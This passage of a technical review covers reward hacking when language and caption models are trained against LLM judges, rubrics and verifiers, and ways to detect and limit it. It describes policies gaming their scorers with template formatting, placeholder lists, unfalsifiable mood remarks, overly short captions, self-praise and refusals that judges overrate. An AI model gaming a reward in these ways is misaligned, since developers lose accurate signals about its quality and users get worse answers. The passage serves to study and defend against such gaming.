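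The main risk is that the reward model is trained on its own judgments. If it wrongly scores a confident but false response higher than a better one, the update reinforces that error. Huang, Xia and colleagues reasonably argue that random errors cancel out over many examples, but consistent errors would not. Cooper avoids this problem by using a program to choose its examples. R2M covers a wider range of tasks, but its source of correction is less reliable. R2M's reward model was also at least as large as either conversation policy, so the experiment doesn't test a scorer that is clearly weaker than the policy.

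### Dropping criteria at random

A rubric can keep rewarding the same shortcut even if the judge applies every criterion correctly. Many rubrics include general criteria such as "well organised", and a policy may satisfy these by starting every answer with a bulleted summary, whatever the answer contains. Training then reinforces the habit across thousands of prompts.

Yang, Guo and colleagues tried to weaken such habits by ignoring a random part of each rubric at every step. They named the method after dropout, a standard technique that switches off random units in a neural network during training so that the network can't depend on any one of them. Rubric dropout works as follows:

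1. For each prompt, a program randomly drops a set fraction of the criteria, usually 30% or 50%, but always keeps at least three.
2. It scores all 16 responses to the prompt on the same remaining criteria.
3. It makes a new random choice at the next training step, and reference evaluations always use the full rubric.

The reward is the total weight of the kept criteria that the response meets, divided by the total weight of all the criteria the program keeps. Suppose a rubric has six criteria with weights 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and a response meets those worth 6, 4 and 2. With all six criteria, the reward is 12/21, or 0.57. If the program keeps only the criteria worth 5, 4 and 1, the reward is 4/10, or 0.40. If it keeps those worth 6, 3 and 2, the reward is 8/11, or 0.73.

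GRPO compares responses to the same prompt with each other, so they must all be scored on the same criteria. Otherwise a poor response could beat a good one just because its criteria were easier.

Dropout makes the reward noisier for responses that depend on one criterion. Suppose two responses each lead the group's average by 4 points before normalisation. The first gets its whole lead from one criterion, and the second leads by 1 point on each of four criteria. If the program drops each criterion with probability one half, both lead by 2 points on average, but the standard deviation of the lead is 2 points for the first and 1 point for the second. The first loses its whole lead half the time, and the second loses it one time in 16.

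Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this as an intuition for why dropout might slow the learning of shortcuts, not as an established explanation. The calculation also suggests that dropout doesn't remove the incentive to use them. Both responses keep the same average lead, so the policy is still rewarded for a shortcut, but it gets a less steady signal to learn from.

### What rubric dropout achieved

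The reference scores below are averages over steps 400 to 600, after the policies trained without dropout had started to decline:

| Policy | Medicine: no dropout | Medicine: 30% | Medicine: 50% | Science: no dropout | Science: 30% | Science: 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

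The largest gain was 7 points, for the 8B policy on science. Dropout also reduced the share of criteria that GPT-4o-mini accepted and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected, while the training reward stayed about the same. At step 600, the improvement in medicine was greatest on criteria about taking the patient's context into account, where the 8B policy met 44.0% with 50% dropout and 31.3% without it. This is consistent with dropout protecting the substance of answers more than their presentation.

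Dropout reduced the decline but did not stop it. By step 600, the 8B policy's science score had fallen 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with 50% dropout. Stopping training at the right time would have helped more, because the policy trained without dropout peaked at 67.5, about 10 points above the late average with dropout. In medicine, peak scores were nearly the same with and without dropout. Dropout is therefore most useful for limiting the decline when developers can't measure the peak reliably.

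The medical gains are also uncertain. Yang, Guo and colleagues twice trained the 4B medical policy with 50% dropout. One run averaged 26.2, which gives the 3-point gain in the table, but the other averaged 23.1, slightly below the score without dropout. They trained almost every other combination only once. The 7-point gain on science is larger than the difference between these two runs, but without repeats it's hard to say how much of it would replicate.

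The best fraction to drop varied between policies and subjects. In medicine, the 8B policy did slightly worse with 60% dropout than with none, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that mattered. A method that reweights the rubric towards the criteria on which the group's responses differ most ended at 27.0, below the 28.2 for the ordinary reward, though Yang, Guo and colleagues tested a modified version of it. They suggest that this reweighting concentrates the reward on the criteria the policy is learning to game.

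Dropping criteria independently works poorly when several criteria reward the same thing, because at 50% dropout, three near-identical criteria disappear together only one time in eight. Yang, Guo and colleagues therefore grouped criteria with similar wording and dropped each group together, so all three would disappear about half the time. In the six comparisons they report, this raised the late reference score by 0.8 to 2.8 points over independent dropout. The largest gain comes from the 4B medical runs, where independent dropout scored 1.1 points higher in the other pair of runs.

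Rubric dropout adds almost no computation, since the judge marks the whole rubric in one call anyway. But it can't correct a judge that wrongly marks a criterion as met every time it appears, or a rubric that never penalises length. By the end of ordinary training on science, every response ran to the maximum length. A length limit might have been an easier way to prevent some of the damage that dropout reduced.

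### Rotating an answerer's questions

Rubric dropout could be adapted for answerers. At each step, a program would choose a new subset of an image's questions and use it for every caption of that image. No experiment described here tests this, so what follows is an inference.

CapRL already draws questions at random, but it drops few of them. With five questions and eight draws, each question has a 17% chance of being left out ((4/5)^8). With three questions, the chance is 4%. To match 50% dropout, the program would need to draw fewer distinct questions from a larger pool.

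Rotation would probably also help less than it does with rubrics. CapRL's questions are already specific to each image, and the captioner never receives them, so there are few general criteria it can satisfy with a template. But the types of question repeat, so if most are about colours, numbers or printed text, the captioner can learn to list those details for every image. Dropping all the colour questions at once, as in the grouped version of rubric dropout, would disrupt this pattern more than dropping one of them.

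Writing new types of question, such as ones about how the people in a photograph are related, might help more than rotating old ones, because rotation does nothing about false statements that no question covers. However, a larger pool of questions takes more work to write and filter.

### Penalising length

Rotation doesn't address captions that are accurate but too long. CapRL++ handles these with a separate length reward. A caption of up to 2,048 tokens gets 1, a caption of more than 3,072 tokens gets 0, and between those limits

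length reward = 1 − (number of tokens − 2,048) / 1,024.

A caption of 2,560 tokens therefore gets 0.5. The total reward includes this term multiplied by a weight, β. In the version with eight questions, one more correct answer adds 0.125 to the accuracy reward. If β were 1, adding text to a caption already over the lower limit would raise the total reward only if it led to another correct answer for every 128 extra tokens.

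The length reward takes almost no compute, and it stopped the runaway growth that Yang, Xing and colleagues saw in their video captions. But when every caption in a group is below 2,048 tokens, they all get the same length reward and it has no effect, so it would not have shortened CapRL-3B's captions.

A lower length limit would affect such captions, but some images need more text than others. A full description of a dense infographic may take ten times as many words as one of a photograph of a frisbee. The length of a good reference caption for the same image is a more flexible guide.

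### Rewarding accuracy, coverage and readability together

Ye and colleagues use reference captions in this way in BalCapRL, Apple's method for training captioners. It replaces the answerer with three rewards:

- *Correctness* is the share of the caption's statements that a vision-language model confirms and that describe something a person could point to in the image.
- *Coverage* is the share of the reference caption's facts that the policy's caption states or implies.
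- *Language quality* is a language model's average rating of the caption's clarity, fluency and coherence. It becomes zero if the caption is too short or too long compared with the reference.

The correctness reward covers every statement in a caption, which an answerer's questions do not. If a caption makes ten statements and one describes a dog that isn't there, its correctness can be at most 0.9. GPT-5-mini wrote the reference captions for about 90,000 images, and GPT-4o-mini was the judge in the main experiments.

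BalCapRL improved all three models that Ye and colleagues trained. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the DCScore for correctness and completeness rose from 46.0 to 53.4, the CaptionQA score for usefulness from 74.9 to 79.1, and the CapArena score for preference from 13.7 to 28.5. The older LLaVA-1.5-7B also improved on all three measures. The 3-billion-parameter version scored higher than CapRL-3B on correctness and preference but lower on usefulness, so BalCapRL gives up some of the detail that helps an answerer.

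Ye and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. These results are for the 3-billion-parameter model:

| Training | DCScore | CaptionQA | CapArena | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 43.3 | 70.0 | −34.0 | 131 |
| Full method, with equal weights | 52.0 | 75.0 | −12.0 | 203 |
| Without the correctness reward | 41.2 | 73.6 | −13.8 | 163 |
| Without the coverage reward | 51.8 | 74.9 | −19.3 | 152 |
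| Without the requirement that details be visible enough to point to | 39.2 | 63.5 | −85.7 | 240 |
| With the rewards added before GRPO normalises them | 38.0 | 67.0 | −71.8 | 96 |

Small differences in CapArena scores may mean little, because the full method scored −12.0 in one table and a run with apparently the same settings scored −19.0 in another. The larger differences are more informative.

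Without the pointing requirement, the policy filled its captions with remarks about mood and composition. One caption of three stone blocks praised their balance and harmony at length. A judge can't easily reject such remarks, because nothing in the image contradicts them. The requirement prevents this way of gaming the correctness reward, but Ye and colleagues acknowledge that it may also undervalue reasonable inferences, such as the inference that people in a photograph are celebrating.

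How the rewards are combined also matters. If GRPO adds them first, a caption with high correctness and low coverage can get the same total as one with low correctness and high coverage. A reward that varies widely between captions can also outweigh one that varies only slightly. BalCapRL instead calculates a separate advantage for each reward and then adds the advantages. Without this step, training with the same three rewards made the captioner worse on all three benchmarks.

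### Choosing a length limit

Removing the length rule revealed another way to game the rewards. BalCapRL's average caption length fell from 131 to 81, whereas CapRL's captions grew. This is probably because CapRL rewards the number of questions a caption can answer, which favours adding details, while BalCapRL's correctness reward is the share of statements that are true, which a captioner can raise by making only a few safe statements.

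A maximum length therefore wasn't enough. When Ye and colleagues limited captions to three times the reference's length but set no minimum, the average was still only 80. Requiring at least half the reference's length fixed this. The choice of maximum then involved a trade-off:

| Maximum length, relative to the reference | DCScore | CaptionQA | CapArena | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same length | 46.1 | 74.0 | −17.7 | 121 |
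| Twice as long | 52.0 | 75.3 | −19.0 | 203 |
| Three times as long | 54.0 | 75.9 | −62.7 | 313 |
| Four times as long | 55.4 | 75.9 | −54.0 | 322 |

Going from twice to three times the reference's length added 2 points for correctness and completeness and less than 1 for usefulness, but preference fell by almost 44 points. A developer might accept that for captions used to train other models, but probably not for captions meant for people.

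Unlike CapRL, BalCapRL needs a reference caption for every image and several judge calls to split captions into statements, check them against the image and rate the language. Poor references can also make the results worse. When Ye and colleagues used the dataset's original GPT-4V captions as references, DCScore fell from 52.0 to 46.8, below the 51.8 they got with no coverage reward.

Adding BalCapRL's correctness check to an answerer's reward might combine their advantages. The answerer would reward useful detail, and the check would penalise false details that no question covers, such as an invented dog. Neither Ye and colleagues nor CapRL++ tested this combination. The check would still rely on a vision-language model's judgment, so the policy could learn to make false statements that this model tends to accept.

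## How can gaming be detected, and what if no better judge exists?

Developers can't detect gaming from the training score alone, because gaming raises it. In each of the four main runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, the training verifier's score peaked at or near the last checkpoint, even when the panel's score had peaked long before. Developers therefore need another measurement, usually from a better judge.

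### Scoring the same outputs twice

The standard check is to take the policy's outputs at regular points in training and score them with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. Yang, Guo and colleagues did this in their rubric dropout experiments, looking for the point where the stronger judge's score began to fall while the training judge's kept rising.

They ignored the size of the gap between the two scores, because a biased judge can produce a gap without any gaming. Suppose the true quality of a policy's outputs goes from 50 to 60 and then back to 55 over three checkpoints. A reference judge that always scores 10 points too low gives 40, 50 and 45. The gap is 10 points wider at every checkpoint, but the score still peaks at the second checkpoint. A constant bias moves the whole curve up or down, so it can't make one curve fall while the other rises.

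Constant error rates are also harmless. If a judge accepts 90% of the criteria that a response meets and 20% of those it doesn't, then

judge's score = 0.2 + 0.7 × true share of criteria met.

This flattens the curve but keeps its direction, and a developer who knows the two rates can calculate the true share. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes such rates in its estimates instead of treating the judge's verdicts as the truth.

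The reasoning fails if the judge's errors change along with the policy. Suppose the true share stays at 50%, but the policy learns to write so that the judge accepts 40% of unmet criteria instead of 20%. The judge's score rises from 0.55 to 0.65, and correcting it with the old error rates gives an estimated true share of 64%. This is probably what happened with Liu and colleagues' Llama policy, which got high scores from two larger judges for responses that refused the user's request. The opposite error is also possible. A reference judge that penalizes bullet points would give falling scores to a policy that uses more of them, even if the content stayed as good.

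Yang, Guo and colleagues acknowledged this weakness and looked for other evidence of gaming. At the end of training, GPT-4o-mini rejected at most 3.1% of criteria that Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted, so nearly all their disagreements were over criteria that GPT-4o-mini accepted and Claude rejected. This comparison still relies on Claude's verdicts. The policy's outputs are better evidence because late in ordinary training they consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, which anyone can recognise as poor answers.

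### Why a second judge may share the first one's mistakes

The reference judge should come from a different model family because related models make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same provider. A judge that would have given the same wrong answer tends to mark it as right. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84, and some of this relationship remained after controlling for accuracy.

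Choosing another provider may not help as much as it seems. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of responses for which the better response was known. The judges were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. The researchers convert this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

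effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation).

If the errors of three judges have an average correlation of 0.56, the panel is equivalent to 3/(1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4, independent judges. The average error correlation was nearly the same among frontier judges from different providers (0.42) as among three Gemini models (0.40).

Frontier judges shared far fewer errors with small open models (a correlation of only 0.07). Adding five small judges to six frontier ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, versus 93.3% for three frontier judges alone, so a more independent group isn't always more accurate.

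A different kind of judge may not make independent errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and specialised decision models made many of the same errors when marking responses against rubrics. Both studies used fixed responses. A policy trained against one judge could make the overlap worse by learning to produce outputs that all the judges overrate.

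### What human ratings add

People don't share a language model's training, and experts can look up a claim before accepting it. Mahmoud and colleagues used about 3,200 expert labels in each subject to check both their panel and the two training verifiers. GPT-4o-mini had a macro-F1 of 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. GPT-OSS-120B had 80.2 and 80.1, about the same as the members of the panel that was supposed to check it.

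However, the labelled responses came from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, not from policies trained against either verifier. The comparison shows that the panel could grade ordinary responses, but not that it stayed accurate once a policy had learned to satisfy a verifier. Expert labels for responses from the last few checkpoints would have tested that accuracy more directly.

Expert time is the main constraint. *EuroExec* (2026), which tests language models on business executives' decisions, describes human evaluation as the best method for open-ended tasks, but had an expert's ideal answer for only 33 of its 413 questions. Small changes are also hard to detect in small samples. If people rate 300 responses from each of two checkpoints and find about half acceptable, the difference in acceptance rates has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. A fall of 5 points could easily be due to chance.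 Rating the same prompts at both checkpoints would reduce the error somewhat.

When people serve as the reference, their errors can also change as the policy is trained. In a study by Wen and colleagues, evaluators had three minutes per question and accepted more wrong answers after the policy was trained than before. Giving people more time and access to sources would probably help, but they could then rate fewer responses.

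### Looking for patterns in the training record

A developer can also look for the shortcut itself. Wang, Hao and colleagues built a language-model agent that reads a run's prompts, outputs, rubrics and training scores. It compares early outputs with late ones, guesses which feature the policy may be exploiting, counts how often that feature appears and narrows down when it began to spread.

They tested the agent on the six runs in which their policy had exploited a planted bias, without giving it the judge's normal score or telling it what the bias was. The best version detected gaming in all six, and its estimate of when the gaming began was off by an average of 20 steps. Two simpler monitors, which examined each step separately, failed to detect gaming in three of the six. A single response that praises itself may look harmless, and the problem becomes obvious only when most responses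 start doing it.

Each of these runs had only one planted bias, whereas a real judge may have several. All six runs contained gaming, so the comparison doesn't measure false alarms. The agent doesn't have to judge quality, but it used models much more capable than the 4-billion-parameter policy.

Knowing when gaming started in one training run doesn't give a safe stopping point for the next. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, found that the onset of gaming varied substantially between repeated runs of the same training on coding tasks, so they predict a range of likely onsets instead of a single step. This variation is also a reason for caution about the many experiments that trained each policy only once.

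### A check that uses only the policy

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a measure that needs no outside judge, the *self-internalisation gap*. It compares how probable the policy finds a response with and without the rubric in its instructions. For each of 300 test prompts, the policy writes ten responses while it has the rubric. The same policy then calculates the log-probability of each response twice, once with the rubric and once with only the prompt:

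gap = average of (log-probability per token without the rubric − log-probability per token with the rubric).

If a response's average log-probability per token is −0.85 without the rubric and −0.60 with it, the response contributes −0.25 to the gap. The gap is normally negative because the policy wrote the responses with the rubric available. It gets closer to zero as the policy becomes more likely to write the same responses without the rubric.

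This works because the policy already writes good responses when it has the rubric. In medicine, the panel gave such responses an average score of 0.75 even before training, compared with the 0.38 that the policy reached without the rubric after training with the weaker verifier. As the policy improves, its ordinary responses become more like the ones it writes with the rubric. When it starts to satisfy the verifier in some other way, the gap between the two kinds of response stops closing or widens again.

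In the four main runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97 over training, and the two measures peaked within 100 steps of each other. In the medical runs with the weaker verifier, the two measures peaked at the same checkpoint for the 7- and 14-billion-parameter policies. For the 32-billion-parameter policy, the gap peaked at step 325 and the panel's score at step 400.

The correlations are less impressive than they look, because any two measures that rise through most of a run will be highly correlated. The peaks are a better test, but with the stronger verifier they all came near the end of training, so only the runs with the weaker verifier can show whether the gap detects a decline. All of this evidence comes from the developers of the method, who trained each policy once.

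Stopping at the gap's peak also had little practical benefit in these runs. Across the three medical policies, it lost at most 0.13% of the panel's score, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping at the training score's peak. The gap would be more useful in runs where quality falls further.

More importantly, the gap can't detect a bad rubric. In the medical run with the stronger verifier, the gap kept closing until the end, even though the panel preferred the starting model's responses when judging without the rubric.

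For an answerer, a similar measure could compare how probable a caption is with and without the questions in the captioner's instructions. Nobody has tested this, and it would have the same limitation, since it can't detect false statements that no question covers.

### When a better policy makes its verifier look worse

Developers also need to check the scorer. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) shows that an obvious check can make a good verifier look faulty because the policy has improved. In this check, developers collect fresh outputs from the policy, find out which ones succeed, and see whether the verifier scores successes above failures. If the result gets worse, they retrain the verifier on the new outputs.

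They again study AUC, which here is the chance that the verifier scores a success above a failure. Ties count as half, so guessing gives 0.5.

Suppose an output succeeds only if it meets two conditions, F and M, and the verifier's job is to check F. On a mathematics problem, F could be putting the final answer in a box, as instructed, and M could be getting the answer right. Some failures have no box, while others have a box with a wrong answer inside. If q is the share of failures that already satisfy F, then

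AUC = (1 − q) × skill on F-failures + q × skill on the remaining failures.

Each skill is the AUC for comparing successes with that kind of failure. The formula averages over pairs, since a fraction 1 − q of them contain an F-failure and a fraction q contain a failure that satisfies F.

Now take a verifier that checks F perfectly, giving 1 if there is a box and 0 if there isn't. It scores every success above every F-failure, so its skill there is 1. A boxed wrong answer gets the same score as a boxed right one, so its skill on the remaining failures is 0.5. Its AUC is therefore

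(1 − q) + q/2 = 1 − q/2.

When q is 0.97, this is 0.515, so the verifier appears to be guessing even though it makes no mistakes about F. Cieślak and Łubiński measured this value for a perfect feasibility checker on an engine-design task, where the policy had learned to produce mostly feasible designs but often missed the required mass.

They found the same effect with a learned verifier on GSM8K. Training used direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of better and worse responses.

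| GSM8K | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Responses with a boxed answer | 42% | 98% |
| Responses that succeed (boxed and correct) | 30% | 65% |
| Failures that already have a boxed answer (q) | 0.16 | 0.96 |
| Format verifier's skill on unboxed failures | 0.997 | 0.995 |
| Its skill on the remaining failures | 0.507 | 0.489 |
| Its measured AUC | 0.919 | 0.506 |

The verifier recognised the format as well after training as before. Its AUC collapsed because the policy had almost stopped making the mistake the verifier could detect.

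After such a collapse, the AUC may contain no information about the verifier's real skill. From the formula, the verifier's skill on F-failures must lie between (AUC − q)/(1 − q) and AUC/(1 − q), within the limits of 0 and 1. For GSM8K, that range is 0.90 to 1 before training and the full 0 to 1 after it.

The measure can rank a worse verifier above a better one. On the engine task, a learned checker that made some mistakes about feasibility had an AUC of 0.532, higher than the perfect checker's 0.515. Its scores happened to contain a little information about the mass, and almost all the remaining failures were designs with the wrong mass.

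### Retraining the verifier without damaging it

A developer who sees a low AUC may retrain the verifier on the policy's latest outputs, but this can do harm. If the labels record overall success, training pushes the verifier to predict F and M together. If they record F correctly, the new data may still contain too few F-failures for the verifier to learn to recognize them.

Cieślak and Łubiński tested this with language models that designed programs to process heart recordings. F required a program to run within a device's time and memory limits. The verifiers were small neural networks and sets of decision trees, each with an AUC of 1.000 for recognising whether a program met the limits. After retraining on success labels, the networks' AUC fell to 0.88 and 0.91 and the trees' to 0.57 and 0.52. When the retrained verifiers helped choose one program out of 16, the chosen program broke the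 limits 1 to 6 percentage points more often.

Correct labels for F prevented most of this damage, but the AUC still fell to 0.765 in one of the four settings. When the researchers also added an equal number of outputs from the untrained policy, which included many more F-failures, the AUC stayed at 1.000 in all four.

They recommend testing a verifier directly on failures of the condition it is meant to check, and keeping such failures in its training data. New examples can become rare after training. On GSM8K, collecting 100 unboxed failures would take about 120 failures before training and about 2,500 afterwards. A developer can instead mix saved failures in known proportions. The AUC on a mix is the weighted average of the AUCs on each kind of failure. If it is 0.9 when 20% of the failures are of other kinds and 0.6 when 80% are, the verifier's AUC must be 1 on failures of the condition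 and 0.5 on the rest, which is what a perfect checker of that condition would score.

The measurement problem follows from the formula, so it applies to a verifier of any size. The evidence about retraining is narrower, because Cieślak and Łubiński did not retrain a verifier as large as a language model or use a retrained verifier as the reward in further training.

A test set of old failures also can't show whether the policy has found a new way to fool the verifier. In another engine-design test, a generator produced designs far outside the normal range. The verifier gave them a 0.9999 probability of being feasible, but only 1.8% were. A test set therefore needs both old and recent failures, with labels that don't come from the verifier.

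An answerer's AUC could drop in the same misleading way. A good caption contains the details that the questions ask for and makes no false statements, but the answerer mainly checks for the details. As the captioner learns to include them, a growing share of the bad captions will contain the details but also make false statements. The answerer's AUC against overall quality would then fall, even if it read captions as well as before. Retraining it on recent captions could weaken its ability to detect missing details. This is an inference from the formula, not a result from captioning.

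### When the policy is as strong as the best judge

If no judge is more capable than the policy, the standard two-score check is much less useful. An equally capable judge can still catch mistakes, because checking an answer is often easier than writing one and the two models won't fail on exactly the same tasks. It will catch fewer mistakes the more their errors overlap.

Suppose the policy and the judge each get 20% of yes-or-no questions wrong. If their errors are independent, the judge correctly answers 80% of the questions that the policy gets wrong. If their errors have a correlation of 0.56, as Hossain and colleagues found among three frontier judges, the judge correctly answers only about 35% of them. That correlation may not apply to a policy and its judge, but the example gives an idea of how much shared errors can reduce the judge's ability to catch the policy's mistakes.

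A reference judge can also have an advantage other than ability. CapRL's answerer is given only the caption, but a vision model of the same size could check the caption against the photograph. In other tasks, more time, a search tool or the source document could help the judge. Debate also tries to give the judge useful information, though the evidence on whether it helps weaker judges is mixed.

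**Known answers** are the most dependable check because they don't require a better judge. A developer can mix in problems with trusted solutions throughout training and measure how often the scorer accepts the policy's wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* recommends measuring these error rates separately for each pair of model and judge. The developer also needs to repeat the measurements as the policy changes. However, problems with known answers may be easier than the ones the developer cares about, and a scorer that is reliable on easy problems may fail on harder ones.

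**Planted errors** can test a scorer on tasks without a single correct answer. The developer changes one detail in a sound output and checks whether the score drops. For example, changing "red frisbee" to "blue frisbee" should lower a caption's reward if a question asks about the colour. Small changes make a better test than nonsense, since *Judging the Judges* (2024) found that judges detected completely wrong answers more reliably than partly wrong ones. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) similarly builds exploits into the task itself, chosen so that a program can detect their use. Planted errors only test for mistakes that someone has thought of, and a policy may make subtler ones.

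Unseen questions are a particularly suitable way to detect gaming when the scorer is an answerer. The developer holds back some questions about each image and never uses them for the reward. If accuracy rises from 60% to 80% on the training questions but only to 62% on the unseen ones, most of the improvement is specific to the training questions. The unseen questions should include types that the training set lacks, and some should be based on what the captions claim. If a caption mentions a brown dog under a bench, a person can check the photograph. A second answerer should also attempt the unseen questions, with and without the caption, because the original answerer may guess the same way on new questions as on old ones.

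These checks work for photographs because people can see what is in them, even if the captioner writes better than they do. The checks are much less useful for a long proof or a plan whose results will take years to appear, because nobody has an answer key and a person may not recognise a mistake. If the policy and every available judge share a false belief, all the scores can rise together, and neither the two-score check nor the self-internalisation gap would reveal the error.
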